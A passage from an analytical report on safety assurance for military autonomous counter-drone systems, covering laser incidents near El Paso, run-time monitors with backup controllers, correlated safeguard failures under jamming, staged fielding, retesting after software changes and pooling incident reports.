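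In February 2026, US border officers near El Paso fired a borrowed military laser at what turned out to be Mylar balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Later that month, the border agency launched one of its drones without telling the military task force there, and soldiers shot it down with a laser. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed nearby airspace after each incident, according to Ding's *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (2026).

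In March, officials tested such a laser at White Sands Missile Range. DefenseScoop reports that they flew aircraft behind simulated targets to show that the laser would shut off when it detected aircraft signals. It also shut off for an airliner miles away that was approaching Albuquerque, which puzzled the testers until they found the cause. This shutoff was useful evidence because nobody had planned it. The testers also fired the laser at a retired Boeing 767 fuselage for several seconds at the laser's maximum effective range.

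In April the FAA (2026) concluded that the laser system, with its safety controls in place, posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. C4ISRNET (2026) describes a two-layer argument in which the shut-off prevents unsafe firing and, if it fails, the beam reportedly cannot do catastrophic damage to an aircraft even at the laser's maximum effective range. The second layer is valuable because it doesn't depend on any sensor. A reviewer would still ask how the shut-off responds to an aircraft that transmits nothing.

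DroneXL (2026) objects that the agreement did not fix the cause of the February incidents, which was that agencies did not tell each other what they were flying. This is a good objection because the claim about passenger aircraft can be true even if the laser shoots down another friendly drone. The interceptor's case has the same gap, because none of its four claims mentions friendly drones. It needs a fifth claim that covers them, and the evidence would come mainly from a shared flight register and drills between agencies.

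The manufacturer's test record also provides only limited evidence of safety. AeroVironment (2026) says its team has engaged more than a thousand drone targets in over 66 test events without incident. By the 3/*n* bound, a thousand independent engagements would rule out an incident rate above about 0.3 per cent. But the roughly 15 engagements in each event shared a site and a crew, so they amount to fewer than 15 independent trials. Tests against drones on a range also provide little evidence about the risk to aircraft that stray into the beam.

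### A run-time monitor with a simple backup

Engineers can limit what a learned component does even when they cannot verify it. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper, a monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a simpler, verified one when the system nears the edge of its safe range. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use.

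In the interceptor, the learned pursuit software is the main controller. The backup can only brake, turn round and land. The monitor measures position, speed, battery charge, the time since the last radio message and the likely error in the position. It switches to the backup when the distance left to the boundary falls to

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* is the reaction time, *a* is the rate at which the interceptor can brake and *e* is the position error. At 50 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking of 20 metres per second squared and an error of 15 metres, the distance is 10 + 62.5 + 15 = 87.5 metres. The monitor on the X-62A blended the pilot's commands with an escape manoeuvre, whereas this one switches outright, and the backup keeps control until landing.

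The rule depends on how accurately the engineers know the backup's performance. If a damaged motor halves the braking, the interceptor needs 150 metres to stop and will overshoot a limit set for 87.5. Always assuming the worst case is safer, but it makes the interceptor give up more chases near the edge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots. Its method recalculates, during operation, the region from which a backup can recover, and chooses among several backups, so the main controller can have more freedom when conditions are good.

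Jamming that the monitor detects reduces the area the interceptor can use. If the position error grows from 15 to 150 metres, the switching distance rises to 222.5 metres, and an interceptor flying outwards at full speed can use 79 per cent of the cylinder's area, down from 91 per cent. An undetected false signal is worse, because a 300-metre error could let the interceptor stop almost 300 metres outside the cylinder.

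The monitor also cannot tell whether the interceptor is chasing the right target. An interceptor could chase a paraglider without breaking any of the monitor's rules, as long as it stayed inside the cylinder, flew at a permitted speed and kept a good radio link. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar limit in cars, where most filters of this kind check for collisions and road boundaries but not whether a command serves the purpose of the trip. Engineers could add a check on the target's size and speed, but it would need its own sensor and would make the monitor harder to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such a layer restricts the learned controller's authority but does not make the controller verifiable.

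### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose two safeguards protect crewed aircraft from the interceptor. One is a receiver that blocks an attack when it picks up an aircraft's transponder. The other is a radio link to air traffic control, which blocks an attack when a controller's radar shows an aircraft nearby. Each fails in 1 per cent of engagements. The chance that both fail is

P(receiver fails) × P(link fails, given that the receiver has failed).

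If two safeguards each fail in 1 per cent of engagements and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 per cent of engagements, or one in 10,000. But both of these safeguards use radio. If half of each one's failures come from jamming that disables both at once, they fail together in about 0.5 per cent of engagements, or one in 200. That is 50 times as often, even though each safeguard's own failure rate is still 1 per cent.

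An enemy can make both signals fail together far more often. If it jams both during a fifth of its attacks, both fail in at least a fifth of those attacks, whatever the rate was on a test range without jamming. Engineers can reduce the danger to aircraft by preventing the system from attacking when either signal is lost, but the enemy can then disable the depot's defence by jamming one of them.

Adding a second copy of a safeguard gives little protection against a fault that both copies share. *GURU* reports that the main shared faults of concern in nuclear plants are software faults common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors. Richard and colleagues apply this to buying AI systems, since fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same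 reason.

For the interceptor, a camera that estimates the target's size would still work under radio jamming but not in smoke, and an enemy could use both. Testers therefore need to attack the safeguards together and count how often they fail together. Confirming a joint failure rate of 0.01 per cent would take roughly 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Testers can seldom run that many, so the figure nearly always depends on the argument that the safeguards fail independently. A physical limit, such as the laser's limited power, is a better second safeguard because jamming cannot change it.

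### Fielding in stages

Singh's theorem shows why approval cannot rest only on tests done before fielding, since an adversary can wait until testing ends. Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field an agentic system must be ongoing, with conditions under which the evidence is no longer valid and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The same approach suits the interceptor.

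In the first stage, the interceptors stay on their launcher at the depot while the software records what it would have attacked. Each crewed aircraft that passes provides a trial without putting anyone at risk. If 40 pass each day, 75 days provide 3,000 trials. If the software made no false selections in that time and the flights were independent, the results would rule out a false-selection rate above 0.1 per cent.

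The system then launches over empty ground, with the crew approving each launch. Automatic attacks begin in a smaller cylinder, with the crew ready to stop them, a role like that of the safety pilots in the X-62A. The army widens the cylinder last. It should set the conditions for each stage beforehand, and someone outside the programme should check them, because a commander under attack will want to skip a stage.

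The Pentagon has begun something similar with lasers and microwave weapons. In October 2026 it chose four such systems for a counter-drone pilot at US bases, the first to be fielded and tested there under the programme (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). The pilot will gather data on performance, costs and best practices in an operational environment, according to *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026).

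What a force measures during a stage matters. CBS News (2026) reports that, according to officials, a laser on the Mexican border brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone flights there fell by three quarters. The laser may have deterred smugglers, or they may have moved to other routes. Neither figure shows how often the crew aimed at something harmless.

### Retesting after a change

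*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the software and AI models on them must change within days or hours. It calls for demonstrations between 2027 and 2029 of incremental certification, which means approving a change without repeating the whole assessment. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and people who manage each change, and that people may be unable to update a case by hand at this pace.

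A well-organised assurance case shows which claims a change affects, which reduces the work of updating it. Retraining the classifier invalidates the evidence about aircraft and decoys, but not the evidence about the cylinder, provided that the monitor and backup don't use the classifier. A new enemy decoy invalidates the claim about decoys, and a new jammer puts all four claims in doubt.

Testers can also keep a frozen copy of the approved version, which Richard and colleagues suggest for agents that change in service. Testers would then run the old and new classifiers on the same recorded flights and examine every recording on which their decisions differ. If there are 40 such recordings out of 50,000, people can look at all 40. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the opposing team still has to attack the new one.

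### Learning from incidents

People sometimes discover a fault that was there all along, even though neither the system nor the enemy has changed. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) points out that most rules for repeating a weapons review would miss this, because they apply only when something changes. Kwik proposes treating reviews as provisional, continuing them after fielding, actively collecting data from use and imposing any new restrictions without delay.

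Kwik gives a hypothetical example in which several platoons use the same type of autonomous drone for a month. The drone attacks civilians because it misreads a local clothing pattern, but only when it sees the pattern from one angle, so careful tests missed the fault. Each platoon commander sees one strange error and treats it as an accident. If the platoons had shared reports with each other and with headquarters, someone would probably have noticed that the error was recurring before the month ended.

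Pooling reports can reveal a pattern that a single depot would miss. Suppose each of ten depots expects a stray interceptor about once in ten months. A depot that sees one in a given month has little reason for alarm, because the chance of that is about 10 per cent. But the chance that all ten depots see one in the same month by coincidence is about one in ten billion.

Commanders should respond to what they know, even if they don't know the full cause of the errors. In Kwik's example, they know only that the errors involve local civilians. They could stop using the drone, use it only after checking that no civilians are nearby, or keep it for defence in areas without civilians. Kwik rejects flying it whenever nobody in distinctive clothing is visible, because at that point commanders are only guessing that the clothing causes the errors.

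The same reasoning applies to withdrawing the interceptor. If an interceptor attacks a helicopter, every depot with that version should stop automatic attacks until investigators know why. Crews might keep using it with approval for each launch, if they have time to look. Withdrawing only the automatic mode also reduces what an enemy gains by causing failures to get the weapon grounded.

Kwik admits that all this takes people, time and communications, and that armed forces often do it badly. After a strike, they tend to assess whether it achieved its military aim, and rarely count the civilians it harmed. Automatic recording inside the weapon would help, but an interceptor's records may be destroyed on impact unless it transmits them first.

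### Who bears the risk of learning

Learning through deployment exposes people to behaviour nobody has tested. Kwik accepts that the first accidents may be unavoidable and aims to stop them from happening again, but this does not protect those harmed in them. Kwik also cites drug certification as a precedent, but people who live beside the depot have not agreed to take part, as volunteers in a drug trial do.

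Part of the answer is that the alternatives also carry risks. Permanent approval exposes the same people to the same hidden faults and does less to find those faults. Leaving the depot undefended exposes people to enemy drones. Kwik's proposal is also in addition to full testing and legal review, so it does not excuse waiting until the system is used in a village to discover faults that tests on a range could have revealed.

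Introducing a system in small stages limits the harm it can do but also limits what people learn. Suppose a hidden fault harms someone in 1 per cent of engagements. A first stage of 20 engagements has an 82 per cent chance of passing without harm, so the army may widen the system's operating area with the fault still there. If the fault also causes a recorded near miss in 10 per cent of engagements, the same stage has an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one. A staged approach is therefore much easier to defend when the system records near misses and somebody reviews them.

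The objection is still decisive when the first failure could be a catastrophe, such as an interceptor bringing down an airliner. A physical barrier has to rule that out before the system is used, such as a launch site far from any airport and a battery too weak to carry the interceptor to an airliner's altitude. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, recommends caution, pause and review for systems whose effects are unknown or disputed, until states have more experience.

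Most military AI doesn't need an assurance case as full as the interceptor's. If an army required tests against an opposing team and live jamming even for software that forecasts demand for spare parts, it would have fewer testers left for its weapons.

| | Parts forecaster | Target-recommendation system | Interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Its forecasts keep more aircraft flying for the same money | Officers approve fewer wrong targets with it than without it | It stops drones within its limits and spares everyone else |
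| Most useful test | Comparison with past demand | Old target files with known errors, reviewed at wartime speed | Free attacks by an opposing team, with jamming and real aircraft |
| What an opponent can do | Corrupt data, usually without seeing the result | Plant decoys and false information | Watch it, recover wreckage and try again |
| Time to correct an error | Days or weeks | Minutes to days, if reviewers have the time | Seconds or none |
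| Protection when it errs | Spare stock and manual orders | Separate evidence and a reviewer free to refuse | Monitor, backup controller and physical limits |
| What to record in use | Forecast errors | Rejected recommendations and wrongful strikes | Every launch, near miss and lost link |
| When to retest | The fleet or its workload changes | The model, its data or the pace of work changes | The software, the airspace or the enemy's tactics change |
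| After a serious failure | Return to manual forecasts | Suspend it and recheck targets already approved | Stop automatic attacks at every site |
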